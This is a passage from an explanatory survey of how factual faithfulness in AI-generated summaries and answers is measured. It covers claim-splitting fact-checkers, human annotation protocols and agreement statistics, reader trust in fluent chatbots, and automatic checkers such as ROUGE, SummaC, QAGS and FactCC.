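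Each detail added to a claim can make it fail the check. In one example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. A document that confirms the year but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation no longer supports the whole claim. Gunjal and Durrett deliberately generated documents with such gaps and found that unnecessary additions caused wrong rejections in 1.7% of claims with SAFE's rewriting and 9.6% with the simple method.

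*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the checker a fact and its context separately, with an instruction to judge only the fact. This helps when the added context is wrong. In one example, a model had written that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career, which is true, but the rewritten version of the claim gave him another wrestler's real name. The usual method rejected the rewritten claim, while DnDScore accepted the original fact.

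The way a program handles context can change a score more than a better model would. For the same biographies from 12 models, the average score was 33.0% with plain atomic facts, 46.0% when a model rewrote each fact after splitting, and 61.5% when the rewriting came before the splitting and the checker also saw the context. Repeated facts, such as "Dr. Dre was a rapper", caused part of the increase, but removing duplicates lowered the 61.5% only to 59.2%.

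Wanner and colleagues compared the methods with each other rather than with human labels, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. One of their examples of helpful context is false. The checker accepted the claim that Prince Daniel of Sweden belongs to the royal family only after a model had described him as a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, who is actually his brother-in-law.

A prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets a rewriting model answer "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of guessing when the surrounding text doesn't make clear what a sentence refers to.

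### Checking long answers against the web

Biographies suit FActScore because nearly every sentence states a fact about one person. Answers to open questions also contain advice, opinions and explanations, and often no single Wikipedia page covers them. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to check such answers. A language model splits the answer into individual facts, replaces pronouns and vague references with what they refer to, and discards facts that aren't relevant to the question. It then writes search queries for the remaining facts and decides whether the results support them. As Zhao and colleagues point out, long answers can contain hundreds of atomic facts, and each needs several of these steps.

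Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE extracted claims that nobody needs to check, such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split a remark about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, the first being "Longwood House is a place", so the same information counted more than once. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims about an event or a state and keeps details such as time and place attached. The model receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

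Both methods also reward an answer for containing enough information, using a measure called F1@K:

P = S / |C|

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

S is the number of supported claims, |C| is the number of all claims, and K is the number of supported claims needed for full marks on completeness. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims that the tested models make on that kind of question. Suppose K is 20. An answer with 10 claims, all supported, has P = 1 and R = 0.5, and scores 67%. An answer with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, has P = 0.8 and R = 1, and scores 89%, despite its six unsupported claims. Including completeness in the score prevents models from scoring well by saying very little, but it also penalises a short answer when the user wanted one.

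A low VeriScore also doesn't mean that many claims are false. Human annotators checked 320 claims against the search results and found 55% supported and only 2.8% contradicted. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, and VeriScore counts those as unsupported too. For example, no search result confirmed or ruled out the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era.

Claims about how facts are connected are especially difficult to check. One answer said that a karate championship in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation separately, but that doesn't show that one strengthened the other. VeriScore keeps such a claim whole, which avoids the Mount Fuji error, but it often finds no page that supports the whole claim.

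*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) calculated in *VeriFastScore* that the original method needs about 60 model calls and searches, and around 100 seconds, to score a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims. They trained a small Llama model to extract and check all the claims in one pass, which was 6.6 times as fast. Because the search happens before the claims are extracted, the system uses whole sentences as queries, even if a sentence contains an unexplained "she". Its scores for individual responses correlated at 0.80 with VeriScore's, but it missed 15% of VeriScore's claims and gave another 18% a different label.

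Keeping details attached also means that one wrong detail fails the whole claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives partial credit instead. It would represent "Anna Berg won the Holm Prize in 2021" as a core statement, that she won the prize, with the year attached as a qualifier. The checker receives both together but can mark the year alone as wrong. In that case the sentence scores 50%, where VeriScore would give it 0.

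On 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already labelled, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. The human scores count small facts separately, which favours TriQua. The test doesn't measure how well TriQua handles namesakes, because the checker searched only the Wikipedia article about the right person.

Splitting short claims into parts may not be worthwhile. When the evidence was already supplied, a large Qwen3.5 model had an F1 score of 86.2 out of 100 when it judged each claim whole and 85.9 when it split claims with TriQua. A smaller Qwen3.5 model scored 87.6 and 83.5, mainly because a claim fails if any one of its parts is rejected. *ElementCheck* (2026) includes a prompt for deciding whether to split each sentence, in which a model first rates how much the sentence would benefit.

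## How do people judge faithfulness, and how reliable are their judgements?

Researchers usually test an automatic checker by comparing its results with labels from annotators, who read a text against its source and record whether it is faithful. If the annotators miss an error that the checker finds, the test counts the checker's correct result as a mistake. How often this happens depends on who the annotators are and what task they are given.

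### Five ways to label a summary

Take this summary of the Berg source, in which only the year is wrong:

> Anna Berg is a chemist in Oslo. Anne Berg is a physicist in Bergen. Anna won the Holm Prize in 2021.

The main protocols would record the error in different ways:

| Protocol | The annotator's task | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One label per summary | Call the whole summary faithful or unfaithful, or score it from 1 to 5 | Unfaithful, or perhaps a 4 |
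| One label per sentence | Judge each sentence separately | Faithful, faithful, unfaithful |
| Marked spans | Highlight the words that the source doesn't support | "2021" |
| Error categories | Name the kind of error, as in FRANK | Wrong circumstance |
| Attribution | Decide whether "According to the source, …" would be true | True, true, false |

A single label is the quickest to collect, but it doesn't show which sentence the annotator objected to, or whether a rating of 4 reflects one wrong year or a vague sense of error. Marked spans are more informative but harder to compare. If changing either "2021" or "Anna" would correct a sentence, one annotator might highlight the year and another the name, and a program that counts matching words would treat this as a disagreement.

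The attribution test comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), who call it "attributable to identified sources" in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The annotator first decides whether the statement is clear in its context. If a summary mentions both Bergs and continues "She won the Holm Prize in 2021", the annotator may be unable to tell who "she" is, and stops there. This step prevents annotators from choosing the reading that makes an ambiguous sentence correct. If the statement is clear, the annotator puts "According to the source" in front of it and decides whether the result is true. "According to the source, Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø" is false if the source doesn't say so, even if she did grow up there, so the test measures faithfulness rather than factuality.

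Benchmarks often combine data from several of these protocols and reduce the annotations for each text to one yes-or-no label. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) lists the conversion rules for the best-known collections, and the rules differ a lot. SummEval has scores from 1 to 5, and a summary counts as faithful only if every annotator gave it a 5. In FRANK, a summary counts as faithful if most annotators found no error. In CLIFF, where annotators marked individual words, a single marked error makes the summary unfaithful.

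The rule for combining annotators' judgements can matter more than how careful the annotators are. Suppose each of three annotators has a 70% chance of noticing the wrong year. If one objection is enough, the summary has a 97% chance of counting as unfaithful. If two must object, the chance is 78%, and if all three must, it is 34%. None of these rules helps with a borderline case, such as a summary that calls Anna Berg "a leading chemist" because she won a prize. FaithBench, a benchmark from 2025, has a separate "questionable" label for such cases.

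### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of texts on which two annotators agree. This share can be high even when the annotators are poor at finding errors, because most texts are faithful and two people who nearly always answer "faithful" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 summaries. Both call 70 of them faithful and 10 unfaithful. They disagree about the other 20, with each annotator calling 10 of those faithful:

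| | Second: faithful | Second: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: faithful** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **First: unfaithful** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 summaries, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.80. To find the agreement expected by chance, imagine that each annotator hands out the same number of labels at random. Both would say "faithful" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and "unfaithful" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the chance agreement p_e is 0.68. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the annotators actually filled:

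κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed labels for the values in between, and many papers still use them, although the boundaries are arbitrary. On their scale, 0.38 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

The same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60 if both annotators had called half of the summaries faithful, because chance agreement would then be only 50%. This makes kappa hard to compare between studies. The problem grows as models improve, because when errors are rare, a few disagreements largely determine kappa. Suppose each annotator marks only 5 of 100 summaries as unfaithful, and 2 of these are the same. They agree on 94 summaries, but kappa is 0.37, almost the same as in the earlier example.

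Kappa also can't show whether the annotators are right, because two people who both overlook the same wrong year agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. For larger groups, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff's alpha can also treat ratings of 4 and 5 as closer than ratings of 1 and 5.

### Crowd workers and trained annotators

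Crowd workers do short paid tasks through an online platform, usually after a qualification test. They are cheaper than trained annotators and easier to find in large numbers. Agreement among crowd workers is not consistently lower than among trained annotators.

For *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021), five crowd workers and three experts scored each of 1,600 news summaries. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts. The experts then rechecked scores that were far from their colleagues', and their alpha rose to 0.71. The crowd workers had no second round, so the 0.71 is at least as much evidence that people agree more after revisiting their disagreements as it is that experts are more reliable. All three figures cover coherence, fluency and relevance as well as faithfulness.

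Agreement also depends on the text being judged. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, gave crowd workers the same task on two kinds of news summary. Alpha was 0.51 for CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which tend to copy phrases from the article, and 0.34 for the one-sentence XSum summaries, which paraphrase more freely and so leave more room for honest disagreement about what they mean.

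The crowd workers who labelled sentences for FRANK did somewhat better. Fleiss' kappa was 0.58 on whether a sentence contained an error, and on average 91% of the annotators agreed with the majority. When they had to name the kind of error, kappa fell to 0.39. Using detailed categories therefore lowers reliability somewhat, but judging smaller pieces of text seems to raise it. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared giving a long summary one score with judging its small parts separately. On summaries of short stories, judging the parts separately reduced the standard deviation between annotators from 18.5 to 6.8 points out of 100. An annotator who judges each clause has less freedom to decide how much one error should count.

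### Does one wrong sentence make a summary unfaithful?

By the usual definition, one unfaithful sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, so the last sentence makes the summary of the Bergs above unfaithful. But an annotator who gives one label to the whole text may think that two correct sentences out of three are good enough. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether human labels show this leniency, which they call averaging bias.

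They compare two ways of combining sentence scores, the minimum and the mean. If a faithful sentence scores 1 and an unfaithful one 0, the sentences in the Berg summary score 1, 1 and 0. The minimum is then 0, which is the strict verdict, while the mean of 0.67 gives partial credit. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should track the minimum more closely than the mean.

The researchers had no human labels for the single sentences, so they used five judge models, all with open weights and between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Each judge saw one sentence at a time and marked it 1 or 0. The texts came from four benchmarks. AggreFact-CNN contains 1,017 news summaries with about three sentences each. AggreFact-Other has 644 short texts, most of them from answers to questions. The 563 summaries in DiverSumm average more than eight sentences and cover material such as government reports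 and research papers. HaluEval is much larger, with 20,000 news summaries. The table gives the correlation with the benchmark's label, first for the minimum and then for the mean:

| Judge model | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
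| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval. It did better for three of the five on both AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, but many of the differences on those two are well within the margin of error.

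If the judge never erred and the annotators always applied the strict rule, the minimum would always equal the human label, so its correlation with that label would be exactly 1. The mean's correlation would be lower, though often not by much. The formula in the paper gives 0.95 for three-sentence summaries in which each sentence has an independent 90% chance of being faithful. So if the mean does as well as the minimum, either the annotators aren't strict or the judge makes too many mistakes. Mistakes hurt the minimum more, because one false alarm drops a fully faithful summary's minimum to 0 but lowers its mean only a little.

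Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many mistakes the test can tolerate. The limit is 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and the other two benchmarks can tolerate any error rate below 50%. They then labelled the sentences of 100 randomly chosen summaries themselves. The judges disagreed with these labels on 12% to 16% of sentences in AggreFact-CNN and 14% to 29% in AggreFact-Other, which is below the limits. However, the upper ends of the five judges' confidence intervals for AggreFact-CNN run from 22% to 26%, which is above the limit. These figures come from the paper's own table and contradict its statement that the whole intervals lie below the limits.

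The limits also depend on errors occurring independently across sentences. If errors cluster in the same summaries, the mean can correlate better with human labels than the minimum does, even when every annotator is strict. For example, if half of a set of two-sentence summaries are entirely faithful and the other half entirely unfaithful, strict and lenient annotators would label them identically. With a judge that is wrong about 15% of sentences, the correlation is 0.72 for the minimum and 0.81 for the mean.

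The two benchmarks that seem to give the clearest result have further problems. In HaluEval, nobody judged the summaries. Its creators treated the summary published with each article as faithful and had ChatGPT write a false counterpart, so the labels can't be used to learn how annotators weigh one bad sentence. In AggreFact-Other, the software that split the texts into sentences produced so many fragments that the researchers could not judge 54% of the pieces they sampled. As a check, they had also included the maximum, a rule that counts a whole text as faithful if one sentence is. This is not a sensible way to judge a text, yet on AggreFact-Other it matched the labels better than the minimum did for every judge, and better than the mean for two of them. The most likely explanation is that the judges wrongly marked fragments as unfaithful.

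The weak result on the other two benchmarks doesn't rule out lenient annotation either. In a simulation, the researchers made a share of the labels follow a lenient rule, by which a summary passes if at least half of its sentences are faithful. Even with a perfect judge, the mean led by only 0.03 in correlation on AggreFact-CNN when 60% of the labels were lenient, and the two were equal on DiverSumm when 40% were. The correlations are therefore too insensitive to show whether the annotators were lenient.

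### Errors that the labels missed

The manual review in the same study is more convincing. It looked for summaries that the benchmark labels faithful although all five judges had flagged the same sentence or different sentences in them as unfaithful. For up to 25 such summaries per benchmark, one annotator compared every sentence that all five had flagged with the source:

| | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
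|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "faithful" summaries that all five judges flagged | 2% | 40% | 7% | 14% |
| Summaries reviewed | 13 | 25 | 6 | 25 |
| Sentences reviewed | 13 | 28 | 10 | 27 |
| Unfaithful | 10 (77%) | 22 (79%) | 5 (50%) | 24 (89%) |
| Faithful | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unclear | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Between 50% and 89% of the re-examined sentences were confirmed as unfaithful, but the 50% figure is based on five sentences out of ten. One confirmed error credits a football team with a win over Arsenal that the article doesn't support. Other confirmed errors are leftover web page text, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news", which is a fault in a summary but hardly a false claim. The researchers annotated the sentences themselves without seeing the judges' verdicts, but they could guess the verdicts because they labelled only flagged sentences.

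These percentages do not measure the share of human labels that are wrong. On AggreFact-CNN, the judges flagged 2% of the summaries labelled faithful, and about three-quarters of the flagged sentences were confirmed as errors. The review therefore found mistakes in perhaps 1.5% of those labels. The true figure is probably higher, because the review included only errors that all five judges flagged. In the random sample from the same benchmark, the human reviewer found that 28% of summaries mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences, twice the share that the judges found.

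The researchers repeated the exercise on single sentences, using two datasets in which people had labelled each sentence. A model split the sentences into about five small claims each, and the mean again beat the minimum in all ten comparisons. Of 20 sentences that the annotators had accepted and the judges had unanimously flagged, the review confirmed an error in 9. In one, sales-tax collection rose by 40%, but in the source it rose to 40% from 32% a year earlier. Another described support for a resolution as unanimous, although the source records only that "the ayes have it". Current models still make small substitutions and overstatements like these, and labelling a whole sentence hides them just as labelling a whole summary does.

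Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that larger or proprietary judges might be more accurate, that the results depend on the judges' instructions and on how each benchmark converts its labels, and that their manual review is a check, not the main evidence. A harder problem is that an annotator who notices the wrong year and forgives it leaves the same label as one who never notices it. Clearer instructions would help with forgiven errors, but catching missed ones calls for smaller units of text, more time or a second reader. In either case, a checker that agrees more often with such labels may be more forgiving rather than more accurate.

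### Do ordinary readers notice?

Annotators have the source in front of them and are reading to find errors, unlike most people who ask a chatbot a question.

People can tell accurate answers from false ones to some extent. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 participants rated the accuracy of answers that were genuine, slightly false or badly false, and on average they ranked them in the right order. A warning that the text might contain hallucinations lowered the ratings of the false answers without noticeably lowering those of the genuine ones. But many individual readers still believe a false answer even when the average ranking is correct, and the mistakes of 2026 models are often subtler than the ones in that experiment.

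Fluent style, by contrast, can make false answers seem more credible. In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands ran an experiment with a chatbot conversation about *The Lord of the Rings*. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, an eloquent chatbot that gave false information received ratings as high as a curt one that answered correctly. The headline describes the two as equally credible.

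The tie between these two chatbots shows that eloquence can offset false information in users' ratings, but it doesn't establish that participants missed the errors. The chatbots differ in both style and accuracy. If good style adds one point to a rating and the errors take one point away, the ratings come out equal even when every reader has spotted every error. Evaluating chatbots by asking people how much they liked the answer can therefore hide differences in accuracy.

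In an American study, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar also found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). They argue that a conversational tone weakens the usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgement. A reply that addresses the user's exact question also seems tailor-made. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that warmth, too, made users more likely to agree with a chatbot's incorrect answers.

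In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave participants a difficult quiz and concluded that a polite chatbot made them less likely to fall for its errors. This may not conflict with the other findings, because politeness, warmth, eloquence and a conversational tone are different things, and these experiments don't share a common measure. Still, the results are too mixed to conclude that every friendly style makes people gullible.

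Wrong answers from an AI can also make people more sure of themselves. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian news report from July 2026, describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with 3,132 participants. The questions covered small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. With advice from an AI that was often wrong, people gave the correct answer a third as often but were more than twice as confident. Following advice is reasonable when you can barely remember the film, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence of how someone would treat a summary with the source beside it. The rise in confidence is more troubling, because a person who feels sure has no reason to look anything up.

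Users' opinions of a chatbot's answers are a poor substitute for checking them. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, developed a ten-item questionnaire and had 193 people use it to rate chatbot answers to prompts meant to provoke hallucinations. On a scale from −1 to +1, participants rated factual accuracy at 0.34, whether sources could be checked at 0.18 and honest presentation at 0.09. They were evidently more bothered by missing sources and a misleading manner than by wrong facts. But nobody checked the answers, so the accuracy score may reflect good answers or unnoticed errors. The researchers say the scale measures only perceived reliability.

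Whether readers catch an error may depend mostly on whether they check at all. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, users had fact-checking tools, but some always checked and others never did, depending on their own characteristics. People who consulted additional AI sources gave more accurate answers, perhaps because a second chatbot exposed the first one's mistakes, or because careful people are more likely to consult more than one.

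## How does a program check a text against its source?

Few readers compare a summary with its source line by line, but software can do so for hundreds of summaries a minute. One false summary of the Berg source is enough to show how the main methods differ:

> Anne Berg won the Holm Prize in 2019.

Anna won in 2019, and Anne won in 2021. A good method should give a sentence that confuses the two a lower score than a faithful one, such as "The 2019 Holm Prize went to Anna Berg."

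| Method | What it compares | Result for the false sentence | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | The summary with one that a person wrote | 88%, higher than the faithful sentence | Widely used, but for general quality |
| Entity overlap | Names and dates with those in the source | 100%, the same as the faithful sentence | Mostly history |
| Entailment (SummaC) | Each summary sentence with each source sentence | Low, if the model notices the one-letter difference | Mostly history, but newer checkers use the same steps |
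| Question answering (QAGS) | Answers drawn from the two texts | About 50%, with the wrong year exposed | Mostly history |
| Trained checkers | The summary with long stretches of the source | Low, if the training covered such swaps | FactCC is history, newer ones are in use |
| Judge models | The source with the whole summary or with single claims | "Unfaithful", usually with a reason | Widely used |

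### Shared words

ROUGE, which dates from the early 2000s, never looks at the source. It compares a summary with a reference summary written by a person. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

P = shared words / words in the summary

R = shared words / words in the reference

ROUGE-1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "Anna Berg won the Holm Prize in 2019". All three sentences have eight words, so P, R and the final score are equal within each comparison. The false sentence shares seven words with the reference, while the faithful one shares six. Two other versions of the score, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, widen this gap. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

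| | False sentence | Faithful sentence |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 7/8 = 88% | 6/8 = 75% |
| ROUGE-2 | 6/7 = 86% | 2/7 = 29% |
| ROUGE-L | 7/8 = 88% | 3/8 = 38% |

The formula gives "Anna" the same weight as "the", so a wrong name lowers the score no more than a different article does. Rewording lowers it much more, although it does no harm. BERTScore, a later, related measure, compares the numbers that a language model computes for each word in its context, so "received" can count as a near match for "won". This scores paraphrases more fairly, but "Anne" is presumably a near match for "Anna" too. On the news summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, the correlation with human faithfulness labels was 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.19 for BERTScore, where 1 would be perfect.

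The reference summary can also be unfaithful to the source, as the journalists' introductions in XSum often are. A system then gains points by adding the same unsupported details and loses points by leaving them out. Even so, Katwe and colleagues describe ROUGE in 2026 as still the de facto standard for comparing summarisation systems. ROUGE roughly measures whether a summary covers what a person would have covered, not whether the source supports the summary.

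### Names and dates

Entity overlap does use the source. A program marks the names, dates and numbers in both texts and calculates:

entity precision = entities in the summary that also occur in the source / all entities in the summary

The false sentence contains "Anne Berg", "Holm Prize" and "2019". All three occur in the source, so the sentence scores 3/3, or 100%. If the year had been 2020, the score would have been 2/3. The method is good at finding details that aren't in the source, such as the "Nigel" in "Nigel Goldsmith", but it can't find an error that only rearranges what the source contains.

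*Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (2022) uses this measure for summaries of medical research, calling it "precision-source". One of its systems scored 62%. Some of the unmatched 38% may still come from the source, because a program that looks for identical strings will miss a drug name that the summary abbreviates.

*Measuring text summarization factuality using atomic facts entailment metrics* (2024) suggests adding entity disambiguation, which uses context to decide which entity a name refers to. This would help with a summary that mentions only "Dr Berg", but it would not catch the false sentence, where "Anne Berg" clearly means the physicist and the error is in linking her to the year.

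Some early programs tried to check a summary by turning it and its source into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Anna Berg, won, Holm Prize), and looking for the summary's triples among those of the source. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* that this approach had trouble with negation and synonyms. For example, a program may fail to match "Anna Berg won the Holm Prize" with "the Holm Prize went to Anna Berg".

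### Entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Researchers had already trained models to judge entailment between pairs of sentences. For each pair, such a model divides the probability among three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Neutral means that the first sentence neither entails nor contradicts the second.

Models trained on single sentences can go wrong when they receive whole documents. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, show a document of four sentences and a summary of three, the last of which has no support. Given both texts at once, the model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. SummaC therefore works in smaller steps:

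1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. For every pair, compute E_ij, the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest of these probabilities.
4. Average the results over the N summary sentences.

score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E_ij

In the researchers' example, the best support scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average to an overall score of 0.67. A reader can also use the 0.04 to find the sentence that needs checking.

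For the false Berg sentence, a model might produce these probabilities:

| Source sentence | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg, a chemist in Oslo, won the Holm Prize in 2019. | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Her colleague Anne Berg, a physicist in Bergen, won it in 2021. | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The score of 0.30 flags the error, but this result depends entirely on the model treating "Anna" and "Anne" as different people. If it treated the names as spelling variants, the first row might show 0.95 and the sentence would pass. The second source sentence plainly contradicts the summary, but step 3 discards that information.

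A toy example in *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows the same weakness. The source says that the Knicks beat the Rockets and that the fans were excited, and the summary says that the Knicks beat the Bucks. The first source sentence has a contradiction probability of 0.90 and an entailment probability of 0.03. The sentence about the fans has a higher entailment probability, 0.08, so that becomes the final score. The score is low enough here, but it doesn't reflect the contradiction.

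Splitting the source can also cause false alarms. "Anne Berg won the Holm Prize in 2021" is faithful, but the only source sentence about Anne's prize refers to it as "it", so a model can't identify the prize from that sentence alone. Checking "Two colleagues called Berg have won the Holm Prize" requires both source sentences. Blocks of two sentences would solve both problems in this short source. Laban and colleagues also tried such blocks and found that they worked about as well as single sentences.

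Averaging can hide a false sentence in a longer summary. If nine sentences have support of 0.97 and the false one has 0.30, the summary scores 0.90. A second version of SummaC replaces step 3 with a small trained layer that uses the distribution of all the support scores for a summary sentence instead of only the highest. This reduces the effect of a single unusual score, but the last step is still an average.

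The SummaC paper credits the method's success to splitting the texts, but its results suggest that training data mattered just as much. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. With an entailment model trained on one general collection of sentence pairs, comparing whole texts scored 56% and comparing sentences scored 70%. After further training on pairs that differ in small details, both methods scored 72%. A model also needs pairs of that kind to learn to distinguish similar names, such as Anna and Anne.

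Entailment scores are easy to exploit. Maynez and colleagues point out that any document entails its own first sentence, so a system that copies that sentence gets a nearly perfect score, even though the summary may be useless.

### Questions and answers

If a summary is faithful, a question about it should have the same answer in the source. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a method called QAGS. One program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a model writes questions to which they are the answers. A second model then answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary. The score is the average similarity of the two answers:

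QAGS = (1/K) × Σ F1(answer from the source, answer from the summary)

K is the number of questions, normally 20. F1 is the formula used for ROUGE-1, applied to the words of the two answers. The false Berg sentence might lead to three questions:

| Question | From the summary | From the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the Holm Prize in 2019? | Anne Berg | Anna Berg | 0.5 |
| When did Anne Berg win the Holm Prize? | 2019 | 2021 | 0 |
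| What did Anne Berg win in 2019? | the Holm Prize | the Holm Prize | 1 |

The average is 0.5, while the faithful sentence would score 1 if the models made no mistakes. Unlike a single entailment score, the table also shows what is wrong.

Two of the rows show weaknesses in word matching. It gives "Anna Berg" and "Anne Berg" half marks because they share a surname. It does the same in an example from Wang and colleagues, where a summary renames the London Bridge attacker Usman Khan as Faisal Khan. Word matching can also be too harsh. "Six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" were both correct answers to where archaeologists had found some mummified birds, but they score 0 because they share no words.

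The source doesn't answer the third question, because Anne won nothing in 2019. An accurate model would report this, but a less accurate one finds "Anne Berg", "win" and a prize and gives an answer anyway. Maynez and colleagues found faulty summaries whose answers matched the article's by chance. One said that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the article also gave the answer "coal".

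The models that answered the questions were also weak. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions about XSum summaries by hand and found that the model answered 32.5% of them wrongly when it used the article, though the article might have contained the answer, and only 1.75% wrongly when it used the summary. Finding an answer in a whole article is harder than finding it in a one-sentence summary, and each wrong answer from the article makes a faithful summary look worse.

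Later versions fixed parts of this process. QuestEval (2021) lets the answering model mark a question as unanswerable. QAFactEval, by Fabbri and colleagues, does the same and scores a question 0 if it can't be answered from the source. Under that rule, the third question about Anne Berg should score 0 and bring the average down to 0.17. QAFactEval also discards questions that can't be answered from the summary, and replaces word matching with a model trained on 40,000 human judgements of whether two answers mean the same thing.

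Researchers disagreed for some time about whether question answering or entailment was better. On the annotated XSum summaries, Maynez and colleagues measured a correlation with human labels of 0.43 for entailment and 0.04 for question answering. Wang and colleagues reported 0.17 on XSum and 0.55 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries for QAGS, their question-answering method. Their XSum figure is hard to compare with Maynez's 0.04 because they had put the journalist's introduction back into each article, so that first names and similar details had a source. Fabbri and colleagues then found that the choice of question writer and the handling of unanswerable questions made a large difference, and that combining their question-answering method with entailment worked better than either alone.

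Question-answering methods were also slow. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes them as easier to interpret than entailment methods but computationally demanding. Laban and colleagues timed several methods on the same graphics processor. Two question-answering methods processed 23 and 34 documents a minute, compared with about 430 for SummaC and 55,900 for entity overlap.

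### Checkers trained on errors

A model can learn to recognise unfaithful sentences directly if it has enough examples, but human labels are expensive. Kryściński and colleagues made their own examples for a checker called FactCC. A program took sentences from news articles, which are faithful to the article because they come from it, and changed them by simple rules. Applied to sentences about the Bergs, the rules would give results like these:

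| Rule | Original | Changed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into another language and back | Anna Berg won the Holm Prize in 2019. | The Holm Prize went to Anna Berg in 2019. | Faithful |
| Swap a name for another in the source | Anna Berg won the Holm Prize in 2019. | Anne Berg won the Holm Prize in 2019. | Unfaithful |
| Swap a number for another in the source | Anna Berg won the Holm Prize in 2019. | Anna Berg won the Holm Prize in 2021. | Unfaithful |
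| Swap a pronoun | Her colleague won it in 2021. | His colleague won it in 2021. | Unfaithful |
| Add or remove "not" | Anna Berg has won the Holm Prize. | Anna Berg has not won the Holm Prize. | Unfaithful |

This produced just over a million examples, about half of them unfaithful. A BERT model then learned to predict the label from a whole article and one summary sentence.

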